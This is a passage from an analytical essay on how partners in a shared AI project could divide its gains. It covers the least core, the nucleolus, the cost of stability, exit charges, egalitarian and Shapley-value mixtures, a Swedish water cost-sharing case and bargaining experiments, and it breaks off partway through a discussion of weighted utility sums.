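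One remedy is to calculate the shares in two steps, first among blocs and then among the members of each bloc. If both halves of A are in one bloc, that bloc gets 66⅔ again. The partners must agree on who belongs to which bloc, which is easier when a country asks for a second seat than when two companies coordinate in secret.

Data are even easier to multiply. Suppose A and B hold identical data, and a model trained on either set or on both is worth 100. Each gets 50. If B submits a copy under a false name, the three identical contributors get 33⅓ each, so B gets 66⅔ in total. Any rule that distributes the full 100 and treats identical contributors alike gives the same result, so the averaging isn't the cause.

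A rule that resists copying therefore has to hold back some of the money or find out who owns what. Ohrimenko, Tople and Tschiatschek proposed payments robust to replicated data in 2019. A rule could discount data that resemble someone else's, but an honest owner whose records happen to overlap with a neighbour's would also lose money. Sim and colleagues assume honest parties and a trusted central organiser who sees all the data. Hospitals might find such an organiser, but rival governments would probably have to create one.

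## The case for limiting the worst complaint

Every division in Example 2 gives some pair a reason to leave, but that reason is much stronger under some divisions than others. If C receives the whole 100, A and B can gain 80 by leaving. If each partner receives 33⅓, a pair can gain only 13⅓, which may not justify moving staff and machines. Partners who cannot satisfy every group can therefore look for the division that makes the largest excess as small as possible.

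### The least core

The strong ε-core relaxes the conditions of the core by a fixed amount ε. It contains every division x for which

x(N) = v(N), and x(S) ≥ v(S) − ε for every coalition S other than N.

The strong ε-core subtracts the same amount, ε, from what any departing group could get on its own, whatever the group's size. It is the core when ε is zero, and it always contains at least one division when ε is high enough. The least core is the strong ε-core at the lowest ε for which it contains any division. *On extensions of the core and the anticore of transferable utility games* credits these ideas to Shapley and Shubik in 1966 and to a 1979 paper by Maschler, Peleg and Shapley, *Geometric Properties of the Kernel, Nucleolus, and Related Solution Concepts*.

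In Example 2 the excesses of the three pairs always add up to 3 × 80 − 2 × 100 = 40, because each partner's payment counts in two pairs. The largest excess is therefore at least 40/3 = 13⅓, and it equals 13⅓ only when the partners get equal shares.

Example 2 gives equal shares because its partners are identical. *The Nucleolus, the Kernel, and the Bargaining Set* (Iñarra, Serrano and Shimomura, 2019) gives an example with three unequal players, who earn nothing alone and 42 together. Players 1 and 2 can earn 20 as a pair, 1 and 3 can earn 30, and 2 and 3 can earn 40. If each player receives 14, players 2 and 3 together get 12 less than they could earn as a pair. If the players instead receive 4, 14 and 24 respectively, every pair gets exactly 2 less than it could earn, and no other division makes the largest shortfall smaller.

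Iñarra and colleagues compare this reasoning to that of the philosopher John Rawls, who judged a society by how its worst-off members fare. Here, though, the concern is for the worst-off coalition. Player 1 ends up with 4 out of 42 because the other two can do almost as well without it. Protecting the weakest principal, rather than the worst-treated coalition, requires a different rule.

### The nucleolus

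The least core can still leave part of the division open. *The nucleolus of a characteristic function game* (Schmeidler, 1969) proposes taking the divisions that minimise the largest complaint, keeping those that also minimise the second largest, then the third, and so on. Exactly one division, called the nucleolus, survives. If two did, the division halfway between them would do better than either under the same procedure.

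A sequence of linear programmes finds it:

1. Minimise ε subject to x(N) = v(N) and x(S) ≥ v(S) − ε for every coalition S other than N. Call the answer ε₁.
2. Find the coalitions whose excess equals ε₁ in every optimal solution, and fix their payments at v(S) − ε₁. Then minimise ε again for the remaining coalitions.
3. Repeat until the fixed payments leave only one possible x.

A coalition whose excess equals ε₁ in only some of the optimal solutions must stay in the next round, because its complaint can still shrink.

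Suppose A and B in Example 1 could earn 90 without C, instead of 60. C alone would earn 0, so the first programme can give C and the pair a margin of at most 5 each (ε₁ = −5). This fixes C's payment at 5 but allows A anything from 50 to 80. In the second round, the tightest remaining limits are those for B alone and for A and C together. Their margins are equal when A receives 65, so the nucleolus gives A 65, B 30 and C 5.

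With the original values of Example 1, one round is enough. The standalone values add up to 50, so cooperation adds another 50. The largest margin that all three principals can have at once is a third of that gain, so the nucleolus gives 40 + 16⅔ = 56⅔ to A, 10 + 16⅔ = 26⅔ to B and 16⅔ to C. The Shapley value gave them 60, 25 and 15.

| Coalition | Excess under the nucleolus | Excess under the Shapley value |
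|---|---|---|
| A | −16⅔ | −20 |
| B | −16⅔ | −15 |
| C | −16⅔ | −15 |
| AB | −23⅓ | −25 |
| AC | −23⅓ | −25 |
| BC | −33⅓ | −30 |

The difference comes from the tasks A can do with B alone and those it can do with C alone, each set worth 10. The Shapley value gives A half the value of each set. These tasks don't affect the nucleolus, because every pair would lose more by leaving together than either member would lose by leaving alone.

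This makes the nucleolus insensitive to some errors and sensitive to others. If v(AC) were 44 instead of 50, the Shapley value would change slightly and the nucleolus wouldn't change. But if A persuaded its partners that it could earn 46 alone instead of 40, its payment would rise by 4 under the nucleolus and by only 2 under the Shapley value. Partners who choose the nucleolus should therefore be especially careful about the estimates that affect it most, which in this example are the amounts each principal could earn alone.

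Maschler and colleagues found that in superadditive games the nucleolus lies in the least core and also balances the bargaining between every pair of players. Each player's bargaining position depends on the best it could do without the other, with help from any allies. Under the Shapley value, B would lose 15 by breaking with A and going alone, while A would lose at least 20 by breaking with B, so B can ask A for more. Under the nucleolus, each would lose 16⅔.

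### Whether the worst complaint should come first

Maschler later defended the nucleolus by imagining an arbitrator who treats excess as a measure of dissatisfaction and helps the most dissatisfied groups as much as possible before turning to the next. Sudhölter and Peleg (1998), in *Nucleoli as maximizers of collective satisfaction functions*, quote this defence along with his doubts about it. A project is not obviously more stable when a few groups have the lowest possible excess than when their excess is slightly higher and many other groups are much better off.

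Sudhölter and Peleg answer with a test from the economics of inequality. It compares divisions by the running totals of the margins by which groups prefer to stay, added from smallest to largest. A division fails if another division's running totals are never lower and at least once higher. The nucleolus always passes, but other divisions can too, and the Shapley value sometimes fails. In Example 1, neither the nucleolus nor the Shapley value beats the other. The two smallest margins add up to 33⅓ under the nucleolus and 30 under the Shapley value, while the five smallest add up to 96⅔ and 100. So the test allows partners to put the worst complaint first but doesn't require them to.

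A legal case in the Talmud offers some independent support for the nucleolus. Two men hold a garment, and one claims all of it while the other claims half. The first gets the undisputed half and they split the rest equally, so he gets three quarters. Iñarra and colleagues report a 1985 theorem by Aumann and Maschler that extends this rule to a bankrupt estate with any number of creditors. If a group of creditors is worth whatever remains after everyone else is paid in full, the nucleolus is the only division in which every pair of creditors splits its combined share as the Talmud would. Partners winding up a failed AI project with too few assets to meet their claims could divide the assets the same way.

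### The cost of stability

With equal shares in Example 2, an exit charge of 13⅓ on any departing coalition would remove the reason to leave. Someone outside the project could instead pay the partners to stay. *The Cost of Stability in Coalitional Games* (Bachrach, Elkind and colleagues, 2009) defines the cost of stability as the smallest Δ ≥ 0 that gives the game a non-empty core when added to v(N). The outside party pays Δ to the partners as a group, on condition that they all stay, and the partners divide v(N) + Δ among themselves.

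In Example 2 the subsidy is 20, the extra amount needed to pay every partner 40. It is larger than the charge of 13⅓ because it has to cover overlapping claims. The half-time schedule used to show that this core is empty gave each of the three pairs a weight of one half, so lowering every pair's claim by 13⅓ reduces their weighted total by 1½ × 13⅓ = 20.

Bachrach and colleagues also prove upper limits on the subsidy.

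| Kind of game | Largest subsidy needed | Limit in Example 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Any game with an empty core, where ε is the least-core charge | n × ε | 40 |
| Superadditive | (√n − 1) × v(N) | about 73 |
| Superadditive, with values that depend only on a coalition's size | v(N) | 100 |

These limits are far above the true 20, but some games come close to them. One such game has seven partners and seven trios, arranged so that each partner belongs to three trios and any two trios share exactly one member. A group that contains a whole trio can earn 100, and no other group earns anything. Two groups with no member in common can never both earn 100, so the game is superadditive. A stable division must pay every trio at least 100. Adding up the seven trios counts each partner three times, so the total must be at least 700/3 = 233⅓. The project yields 100, so the outside party would have to add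 133⅓.

The subsidy can be hard to calculate when there are many partners. Bachrach and colleagues study weighted voting games, in which a coalition wins if its members' weights add up to a threshold. When the weights can be very large numbers, deciding whether a given subsidy is enough is coNP-complete, so nobody knows a fast method that works in every case. It is quick to confirm that a particular coalition would still leave, but finding such a coalition may take a very long search. If the weights are small whole numbers, the exact subsidy can be calculated quickly, and for large weights a fast method gets within any chosen percentage of the answer. A simpler rule pays each player a share of the prize equal to its weight divided by the threshold, up to the full prize. The total payout is then at most twice the smallest stable one. With only five governments, the calculation is easy because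 a computer can check all 31 coalitions.

### Subsidies for staying and charges for leaving

A subsidy has to come from someone who wants a single project, such as a government that fears a race between two rival AIs. The payer can enforce the bargain alone by stopping payment when someone leaves, but it has to pay even if everyone stays. An effective exit charge costs nothing, since nobody leaves, but the partners need a way to collect it. A court could collect it from companies. A country that has left with its data centres may refuse to pay, so the partners would probably want deposits in advance. In Example 2, if each partner deposits 6⅔ with a custodian, any pair that leaves forfeits the necessary 13⅓.

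The partners can also fund the reward for staying themselves. *On extensions of the core and the anticore* describes a 2009 proposal by Bejan and Gómez to increase the value of the grand coalition by taxing individual players. For three equal partners, a tax of 6⅔ each would raise the 20. This works only if partners who leave still owe the tax. Only those who stay then get their 6⅔ back, so the tax is in effect an exit charge.

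Whether an exit charge is legitimate depends partly on who gets the money. When A and B leave in Example 2, C's income falls from 33⅓ to 20. A charge of 13⅓ paid to C covers that loss, so A and B could hardly call it a punishment. But a large enough charge can hold any division in place. A charge of 80 would keep A and B in a project that paid them nothing. The least core limits this abuse by selecting the division that needs the lowest charge, though it can't show that the partners agreed to the charge freely. The partners would also have to decide whether to charge a partner that leaves because it thinks the AI is unsafe. An exemption seems right, but it would give every departing partner a reason to cite safety.

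An outside payer who cares about only some of the partners may do best to pay the others. Suppose the payer wants to keep A and B together. They earn 80 and split it equally, while C earns 20 outside. C can offer either of them up to 60 to switch. Matching that offer for both would take 120, so the payer would have to add 40. Paying C an extra 20 to leave them alone would also work. C would then have 40 and could no longer offer A or B more than the 40 each already gets. Bachrach and colleagues give a similar example.

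### Sharing the cost of water in southern Sweden

Young, Okada and Hashimoto (1982), in *Cost Allocation in Water Resources Development*, compared these methods on a real planning problem. Eighteen municipalities in Skåne could draw water from two lakes and from groundwater, separately or through a joint network. These municipalities could form 262,143 coalitions, so Young and colleagues combined them into six groups by location and existing pipes. For each of the 63 coalitions of these groups, they estimated the lowest cost of meeting the growth in demand that planners in 1970 had forecast for 1980. The six groups would spend 108.61 million kronor in total if they acted separately and 83.82 million if they built a joint system.

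They then divided that cost in seven ways. One was "separable costs–remaining benefits" (SCRB), a standard method for American reservoirs, which charges each user the cost it adds and divides the rest in proportion to how much more each would be willing to pay. Two others were variants of the nucleolus. One measures a group's excess per member, and the other measures it relative to what the group could save on its own. The table gives the charges in millions of kronor and names each group after its main town.

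| Method | Ängelholm | Helsingborg | Kävlinge | Lund | Malmö | Trelleborg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By population | 10.13 | 21.00 | 3.19 | 8.22 | 34.22 | 7.07 |
| By demand | 13.07 | 16.01 | 7.30 | 6.87 | 28.48 | 12.08 |
| SCRB | 19.54 | 13.28 | 5.62 | 10.90 | 16.66 | 17.82 |
| Shapley value | 20.01 | 10.71 | 6.61 | 10.37 | 16.94 | 19.18 |
| Nucleolus | 20.35 | 12.06 | 5.00 | 8.61 | 18.32 | 19.49 |
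| Per-capita nucleolus | 20.03 | 12.52 | 3.94 | 9.07 | 18.54 | 19.71 |
| Proportional nucleolus | 20.36 | 12.46 | 3.52 | 8.67 | 18.82 | 19.99 |
| *Cost of acting alone* | 21.95 | 17.08 | 10.91 | 15.88 | 20.81 | 21.98 |

The first four methods gave divisions outside the core. Malmö would pay far more than its cost of acting alone under either proportional rule, and Helsingborg would too under the one based on population. Neither rule accounts for the good access to the lakes that Malmö and Helsingborg already had. Under SCRB and the Shapley value, no single group pays more than it would alone, but Helsingborg, Kävlinge and Lund could supply themselves together for 27.26 million, less than the 29.80 million they would pay under SCRB or the 27.69 million under the Shapley value. The nucleolus and its two variants are in the core, as they always are when the core is not empty.

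The municipalities actually divided the costs by population. This didn't surprise Young and colleagues, since the more refined methods depend on demand forecasts that may be unreliable, while population figures are easy to look up. The choice is awkward for the theory because the rule produces the largest complaint in the table, 13.41 million for Malmö. However, that figure is an estimate from a simplified model, and rising costs had begun to bring the population rule into question. Experimental results were closer to the theory. *Cost Allocation in Water Resources* reports that three bargaining games with young scientists at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis in Austria all ended in the core, although three games among scientists are weak evidence about governments.

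### When a better project pays a member less

The Swedish figures also illustrate the defect that Young noted in the nucleolus. If the joint system costs 4 million kronor more than planned and the costs of the alternatives stay the same, Kävlinge's charge falls from 5.00 to 4.51 million. Conversely, saving that 4 million would raise Kävlinge's charge by 0.49 million. Young and colleagues credit Megiddo with discovering this possibility in 1974. In a shared AI project, this defect could give a partner a reason to oppose a cheaper way of training the system.

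The reversal happens because a change in the total changes which groups have the worst complaint. Before the overrun, the trio of Helsingborg, Kävlinge and Lund is one of these groups. Afterwards, they include "everyone but Helsingborg" and "everyone but Lund". Charging Helsingborg and Lund more reduces both groups' complaints, and Kävlinge belongs to both groups.

The per-capita nucleolus avoids the problem by measuring a coalition's complaint as [v(S) − x(S)]/|S|, where |S| is the number of members. It divides any change in the total equally, so each Swedish group would pay about 0.67 million of the overrun. This is because the rule starts from the smallest total payment that would satisfy every coalition short of the grand one, which doesn't depend on v(N). It then takes the difference between this total and v(N) from everyone in equal parts. When the core is empty, the difference is the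 cost of stability. In Example 2 it is 20, or 6⅔ for each partner. The core is also empty after the Swedish overrun, and the estimated costs imply that satisfying every group would take an outside subsidy of about 0.8 million.

In Example 1 the per-capita rule gives 63⅓, 23⅓ and 13⅓, so A gets more than under either the nucleolus or the Shapley value. Dividing by the number of members halves the margins of the pairs, so the pairs that include A now help determine the shares. If the project's yield rose from 100 to 106, each partner would get 2 more.

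Young and colleagues point out that when the core is empty, the per-capita rule can give a member less than that member could get alone, and it can pay a member that adds nothing to any group. They also doubt that partners with very different stakes should share an unexpected cost equally. They prefer the proportional nucleolus, under which partners share such costs in proportion to what each gains from the project. But in their example of three towns in a row, this rule gives all of the $1.6 million saving to the middle town, because neither of its neighbours can save anything without it.

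## The case for equal or need-based shares

The middle town in that example gets the whole saving because it happens to lie between two others. Egalitarians object to letting accidents like this decide who benefits from a joint project. Their objection matters more for a powerful AI than for a water pipe.

One reason is that a powerful AI affects people who had no part in building it. C in Example 1 can't build a model, so its standalone value is zero, yet the AI may change C's labour market and security as much as A's. A company gives shareholders votes in proportion to their capital, but shareholders who dislike the result can sell their shares. Citizens can't leave a country so easily, and democracies don't weight votes by tax paid. If everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it, a shared AI is more like a government than a company.

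Endowments are also largely luck. C has cheap electricity because of its rivers, and A has laboratories partly because earlier generations built universities. John Rawls argued in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that nobody deserves their natural talents or the family they are born into, and that a fair society allows inequalities only if they benefit its worst-off members. Charles Beitz extended this argument to countries and their natural resources in 1979. Rawls rejected the extension in *The Law of Peoples* (1999), arguing that a country's wealth depends mostly on its political culture, and that richer countries owe poorer ones help only until the poorer ones can run decent institutions of their own. On this view, A deserves some credit for its laboratories, though its youngest citizens did not help build them.

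The countries with the least to contribute may also need the AI most. A system that diagnoses illness does more good where few people can see a doctor, and countries often lack both doctors and data centres because they are poor. A need-based division can still differ from an equal one. If meeting basic needs in C required 40, a need-based rule would give C 40, while an equal split would give it only 33⅓.

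The arguments from being affected and from need support different kinds of share. Being affected by the AI is a reason to have a say over it, but doesn't obviously entitle anyone to an equal part of the revenue. Need is a reason to receive money or access, though it does little to settle who should vote on the AI's objective. Partners could allocate control and benefits separately, or give outsiders a financial stake. One proposal for an AI project modelled on the satellite consortium Intelsat would reserve equity for non-member countries.

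Egalitarians also have to decide who should get an equal share. One share per country gives a citizen of a small country more than a citizen of a large one, and B is a company, which has owners rather than citizens. If each principal gets an equal share, A can register as two principals and raise its total from 33⅓ to 50. Dividing by population avoids this but leaves B with almost nothing.

### Gauthier's defence of contribution

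David Gauthier carefully defended the opposing view in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He treated morality as the terms rational people would accept to gain from cooperating. Each person starts from what they could have without cooperation, and can claim at most what the others would lose without them, since the others would rather exclude anyone who asked for more. Everyone then gives up the same proportion of the gains they claim, if such a bargain is available.

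In Example 1, A can claim a gain of 90 − 40 = 50, B 50 − 10 = 40, and C 40. The claims total 130, but cooperation adds only 50 to the standalone values, so each principal gets 5/13 of its claim. Adding these shares to the standalone values gives A about 59.2, B 25.4 and C 15.4, which is very close to the Shapley value of 60, 25 and 15.

Gauthier also held that nobody should start with an advantage gained by making the others worse off. If A can earn 40 alone only because it stopped its partners from buying chips, its starting point should be below 40. The core makes no such correction, so on this point Gauthier is closer to the egalitarians than to a strict defender of the core.

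He accepted that people with nothing to offer fall outside the bargain. If C's data and electricity became useless to the project, C would get nothing, however much the AI changed life there. This is a serious problem because AI may do more and more of the work people are now paid for, and a rule that pays only for contributions would then pay fewer and fewer people. Contribution may still be a good reason for some of the division, but it is hard to accept as the only one.

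### Changing one axiom

The formal case for equal division is close to the one for the Shapley value, because equal division fails only one of Shapley's four conditions, the one that gives nothing to a null player. *Null or nullifying players* (van den Brink, 2007) replaces that condition with one that gives nothing to a nullifying player. A nullifying player makes every coalition it joins worthless, as a partner might if sanctions forced any project with that partner to close. Equal division is the only rule that satisfies this condition and Shapley's other three.

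Example 1's values can be split into seven games, in each of which exactly one coalition earns its value and every other coalition earns zero. In one of these games, A and B earn 60 as a pair. C is a nullifying player there, because any group that includes C earns zero, so C gets nothing. A and B are interchangeable, and the grand coalition has nothing to divide, so they get nothing either. By the same reasoning, everyone gets nothing in the games for the other pairs and for each principal alone. In the remaining game, all three earn 100 together, and by symmetry they split it equally. Adding up the shares from all seven games gives each principal 33⅓.

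Few people would object to giving nothing to a partner that ruins everything it joins. But the argument applies this condition to artificial games where a profitable pair loses everything by admitting a third partner, and real partners would never merge on those terms. A supporter of the Shapley value can therefore accept the condition and still reject the conclusion by denying that additivity should apply to such games, though this reply is awkward for anyone who used additivity to derive the Shapley value.

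### Mixing equality with contribution

Partners who find merit in both views can average them. The egalitarian Shapley values, which Joosten introduced in 1996, pay each principal

αφᵢ(v) + (1 − α)v(N)/n,

where α is a number from 0 to 1. At α = 1 this is the Shapley value, and at α = 0 it is equal division. A principal that adds nothing still gets a fraction 1 − α of an equal share.

The mixtures have their own axiomatic defence. De Clippel and Rozen (2020) showed in *Fairness through the Lens of Cooperative Game Theory* that, in three-player games where nobody can earn anything alone, the only rules satisfying efficiency, symmetry and additivity are linear combinations of the Shapley value and equal division. *Null player neutrality in TU-games* (2026) offers a weaker null-player condition. The Shapley value, equal division and every mixture of the two satisfy it, as do many other rules.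 None of these conditions determines α, so the partners have to choose it.

In Example 1, stability helps with the choice of α. A needs at least 40, and the mixture gives it 33⅓ + 26⅔α, so any α of ¼ or more is enough.

| Division of Example 1 | A | B | C | In the core? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal division | 33⅓ | 33⅓ | 33⅓ | No |
| Mixture with α = ¼ | 40 | 31¼ | 28¾ | Yes |
| Mixture with α = ½ | 46⅔ | 29⅙ | 24⅙ | Yes |
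| Shapley value | 60 | 25 | 15 | Yes |

### The most equal division that holds

Another compromise starts from equality and departs from it only where someone would otherwise leave. Dutta and Ray (1989) developed this idea in *A Concept of Egalitarianism Under Participation Constraints*. The people in their model believe in equality as a social goal but follow selfish preferences in private.

A standard test from the study of inequality compares divisions of the same total. It adds up each division's payments one at a time, from smallest to largest. One division is more equal than another if its running totals are never lower and at least one is higher. In Example 1, a division of 40 for A and 30 each for B and C has running totals of 30, 60 and 100. The Shapley value has running totals of 15, 40 and 100, so it is less equal.

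The most equal division in the core of Example 1 is 40, 30 and 30. A must have at least 40, which leaves at most 60 for the other two, or 30 each if they split it evenly. A short procedure finds the most equal core division in any convex game. The first step is to find the coalition with the highest value per member and pay each of its members that average. In Example 1 this is A alone, at 40, since all three together average only 33⅓. The same step is then repeated among the remaining players, counting the value each group would add to those already paid. B would add 20 to A, C would add 10, and the two together would add 60, so each gets 30. Dutta and Ray, who proposed this solution, proved that in every convex game it lies in the core and is more equal than every other core division.

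Compared with the Shapley value, this division moves 20 from A to its partners and doubles C's share. A division based on need can give C even more. Giving 45 to A, 15 to B and 40 to C is also in the core, but if C got more than 40, A and B would have a reason to leave together.

Outside convex games, the idea is less reliable. Dutta and Ray let a group object only with the most equal division the group could sustain. In Example 2, any pair that leaves must therefore split its 80 into 40 and 40. Consider a division of 40 for A, 40 for B and 20 for C. C would like to replace B as A's partner, but A would still get 40 and has no reason to switch. De Clippel and Rozen point out that whether this division survives depends on how an objection is defined. In the 1989 version, an objection counts if one member gains and none loses, so C's objection succeeds and no solution exists. In a version that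 Dutta and Ray published in 1991, every member must gain, so the division stands, as do the two in which A or B gets 20 and the others get 40. All three divisions are less equal than 33⅓ each, and the partner with 20 gets no more than it could earn alone.

### How people divide joint gains in experiments

Laboratory experiments test whether people bargain as these rules suggest. Murnighan and Roth (1977) used a game like Example 3, in which every deal needed one particular player and either of two others. The core gives the indispensable player everything and the Shapley value gives it two thirds. *Characterizing Multiplayer Free-Form Bargaining* (Lu and Stancsics, 2024) reports that the results came close to the Shapley value, and that the indispensable player got less when the players could communicate more.

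Lu and Stancsics ran a related experiment with 144 students in Zurich. Groups of three had five minutes to agree on how to divide points by typing freely in a shared chat. All three players could earn 100 points together, player A could earn a smaller amount with either of the others, and no group without A could earn anything. The smaller amount varied between sessions.

| Value of A with one partner | Least A can get in the core | A's Shapley value | A's nucleolus payment | A's average payment |
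|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 36⅔ | 33⅓ | about 34 |
| 30 | 0 | 43⅓ | 33⅓ | about 35 |
| 90 | 80 | 63⅓ | 90 | about 41 |

Equal or nearly equal splits were the most common result in every session. Some groups gave up one of the 100 points so that each player could have exactly 33. When a pair could earn 90, A's position helped A far less than any of the theories predict, and A got high payments only in deals that left one player out. In a fourth session, one player added nothing to any group. The core and the Shapley value both give such a player zero, but the students gave that player 20 on average.

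These results favour equality much more than Murnighan and Roth's do. Lu and Stancsics suggest two explanations: their players could talk more freely, and adding a third player usually increased the total. In Example 3, the second data centre adds nothing once the project has the first, so its owner has a weaker argument for an equal share.

Stability mattered more in a larger experiment, reported in Shinoda and Funaki's *The Core and the Equal Division Core in a Three-person Unstructured Bargaining* (2025). In it, 360 students at Waseda University in Tokyo played ten games in groups of three, producing 1,200 group results. The three players could earn 120 together and nothing alone, while the amounts that pairs could earn varied. Groups reached a three-way deal in 285 of 600 cases in the five games with a core, compared with 82 of 600 in the five without one.

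That gap overstates the effect of merely having a core. In four of the five games without one, A and B could earn the full 120 on their own, so they gained nothing by admitting C. In the fifth, which gives a better comparison, the pairs could earn 100, 90 and 70, and 26 of 120 groups agreed on a three-way deal. When the last figure was 50 instead of 70, the core contained exactly one division, and 31 of 120 groups agreed, but only one of them chose that division. When the pairs could earn just 70, 50 and 30, the core was wide and 109 of 120 groups agreed, always on a division inside it. For partners in an AI project, a wide core seems more useful than one that is merely not empty.

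Equal shares were common here too. Of the 367 three-way deals, 148 split the 120 equally. In the game with the widest core, where equal shares are stable, 69 of the 109 deals did so. In many of the other deals, no two players would both have gained by leaving and splitting their earnings equally. This test is weaker than the core and similar to the restriction that Dutta and Ray place on objections.

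But people who like equal shares don't always include everyone in them. *Equal division among the few* (Funaki, Sol and Willinger, 2025) studied a repeated three-person game in which over 86% of the coalitions that formed had only two members. Equal splits between members were the most common division and became more common over time. In Example 2, this would mean 40 each for two partners and 20 for the third, as the 1991 version of Dutta and Ray's solution allows.

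Longer relationships seem to help the player who might otherwise be left out. In *The agencies method for coalition formation in experimental games* (Nash, Nagel and colleagues, 2012), players voted to hand power to one of them, who then divided the money. Groups and roles stayed the same for 40 rounds. In a single round, the strong player often divided the money roughly in line with the Shapley value and the nucleolus. Over all the rounds, the totals were closer to equal division, partly because players tended to vote out anyone who divided the money selfishly. Nearly all coalitions included everyone. Shinoda and Funaki used the same ten games but mostly reshuffled the groups after each round, so their players had less reason to fear revenge. When they both kept groups together and let them chat, three-way deals became more common.

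All of these players had something to gain. To find out what people consider fair when they don't, de Clippel and Rozen asked 286 observers at Brown University to divide money among three other people. In one treatment, the recipients had earned their positions by answering quiz questions, and in another, the researchers assigned the positions at random. In the third, the recipients were imaginary musicians who could earn $900 as a trio, and $800, $600 or $400 as pairs.

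| Division of the $900 | Musician 1 | Musician 2 | Musician 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal division | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| Average choice of 85 observers | 374 | 296 | 231 |
| Shapley value | 400 | 300 | 200 |
| Only division in the core | 500 | 300 | 100 |

Across all the games, a mixture of equal division and the Shapley value described the average choices well. The weight on the Shapley value was 0.61 for the musicians and 0.37 in both other treatments. The observers gave between about 16% and 22% of the total to a recipient who added nothing to any group. In the quiz treatment, the mixture described 93% of observers better than either the nucleolus or the 1991 version of Dutta and Ray's solution did.

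Earning a position by quiz made no difference to the average weight. Someone who thinks luck undermines a claim to a larger share would expect observers to reward the quiz winners more. De Clippel and Rozen suggest that the observers didn't know how hard the quiz was and may have treated both sets of positions as luck. Governments arguing over who deserves credit for a national AI industry would have the same difficulty telling what was earned from what was luck.

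The experiments are weaker evidence about states. The Waseda students earned about $13 each for 90 minutes, and the Zurich students earned about 30 francs for an hour. A student can easily give up a few francs to avoid an argument, but a minister who gave up several billion would have to explain it to voters. The students also knew the value of every coalition exactly and couldn't negotiate in private, while governments can negotiate privately for months. The observers at Brown had nothing at stake, so their choices are evidence of what people call fair but little evidence of when a partner would leave. Nobody in the Waseda, Zurich or Brown games could earn anything alone, whereas A in Example 1 can earn 40 and may regard that amount as its own before any discussion of fairness begins.

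### Whether equal shares drive out the strong

An equal split would give A only 33⅓, so A would leave the project and its partners would end up much worse off. Egalitarians should accept this objection, but it shows only that A must receive at least 40 for the project to be stable, a much weaker conclusion than those who raise it often want. Stability doesn't require giving A its Shapley value of 60, let alone the 90 it could receive at the far end of the core. Anyone who wants to give A more than 40 has to argue for it on other grounds, such as desert or the need to encourage investment.

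Giving A exactly 40 would still be unwise. A would gain nothing by joining, and would leave if it came to believe it could get 41 alone. A division of 45, 27½ and 27½ gives A some reason to stay and takes only 2½ from each of the others. The right size for this margin depends on how uncertain the standalone values are, and the Waseda results suggest that people reach agreements more easily when there is some room.

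A strong partner can also harm itself by asking for too much. In laboratory and online experiments, Wissink, van Beest and colleagues (2021), in *Strength Is Still a Weakness in Coalition Formation*, found that weaker players often turn to each other from the start and leave out the strongest player, because they expect it to claim a larger share. *Too Big to Prevail* reports a similar danger when members can renegotiate the division after a coalition has formed, since members don't want a partner who could demand more later. But weak partners can exclude the strong one only if they can manage without it, which B and C can't do in Example 1.

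In Example 3, the only stable division gives everything to the engineers. To make more equal shares stable, an egalitarian would need an exit charge or an outside subsidy, and would have to persuade the engineers to accept it. The more easily a project can replace its poorer members, the more their shares depend on such measures or on the goodwill of the others.

Equal shares can also discourage partners from contributing, even when nobody leaves. Suppose one of three partners can spend 9 on a better data centre that would raise the yield by 12. With equal division it gets back 4 and loses 5, so it won't build it. If the project repays the 9 first and then divides the remaining 3 equally, every partner gains 1, including the builder. The partners would need to check that the data centre cost 9, but this is much easier than agreeing on how much each of them contributed to the finished AI.

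## The case for a weighted sum of the principals' aims

A partner that recovers the cost of its data centre may still object to what the AI does. One partner may want the AI to work on medicines and another on crops, and the AI can't consult everyone before each decision. On the fifth view, the partners settle such conflicts in advance. Each principal i describes its aims by a utility function Uᵢ, which gives every outcome a number, and the partners agree on a weight wᵢ for each principal. The AI then follows the policy π that maximises

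w₁E[U₁; π] + w₂E[U₂; π] + … + wₙE[Uₙ; π].

A policy π is a rule for what to do after any series of observations, and E[Uᵢ; π] is the utility that principal i expects from it.

### Why a sum

The best-known argument for adding up utilities comes from the economist John Harsanyi's *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). Applied to a shared AI, it assumes that the principals and the AI all rank gambles by expected utility, and that the AI is indifferent between two gambles whenever every principal is. The AI's valuation of an outcome can then depend only on the list of the principals' utilities. The AI must also value a fifty-fifty gamble between two such lists at the average of their values. Only a weighted sum of the principals' utilities, plus perhaps a constant, meets both requirements.

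*Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) notes that Harsanyi's original proof contained a mistake, which later authors repaired in several ways. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) shows that his conclusion holds approximately when his assumptions nearly hold.

There is also a geometric argument for a weighted sum. A policy is efficient, or Pareto optimal, if no other policy would make one principal better off without making another worse off. Each policy can be shown as a point on a graph, with A's expected utility on one axis and B's on the other. If the AI can also choose between policies at random, the attainable points form a convex set, meaning one without dents. For any efficient point, there is then a straight line through it with the whole set on one side, and the slope of that line gives the weights.

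If the set of feasible utilities is not convex, an efficient option may not maximize any weighted sum. Suppose the AI can give partners A and B utilities of 30 and 0, 0 and 30, or 12 and 12. Without random choice, 12 each is efficient, but for any weights, one of the other two options has a higher weighted sum. If the AI can toss a coin between those two, each partner can get an expected utility of 15, so 12 each is no longer efficient.

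Che, Kim and colleagues (2020) point out in *Characterizing Pareto Optima* that, conversely, a policy that maximises a weighted sum is certain to be efficient if every weight is positive. But if B's weight is zero, the AI may waste something that B wants and A doesn't. The paper removes such waste by having the AI maximise again, with positive weights, among the policies that tied for the highest sum.

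### Choosing the weights

These results give little guidance on whose aims should count most. Critch (2017) observes in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* that serving player 1 without regard for player 2 is also efficient, but two nations would be unlikely to agree to it.

If everyone must also be treated symmetrically, the weights are equal and the result is a plain sum. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) describes this argument as a justification for adding up users' utilities when developers train language models on people's preferences. But equal weights are meaningful only once the partners agree on a common scale. If A reports its utilities on a scale from 0 to 100 and B from 0 to 10, A's aims count for ten times as much.

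*Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) avoids the common scale by averaging choices instead of utilities, so A's preferred option might be chosen 60% of the time. This can be wasteful. If each of two partners would take the whole of a resource, the method in effect draws lots for it, even when both would rather share it than take that gamble.

Stability gives the partners a way to narrow down the weights. For any proposed weights, they can run the following test:

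1. Find the policy the AI would follow and the utility uᵢ that each principal would expect from it.
2. For every smaller coalition S, find the largest t for which an AI built by S alone could give each member i at least uᵢ + t.
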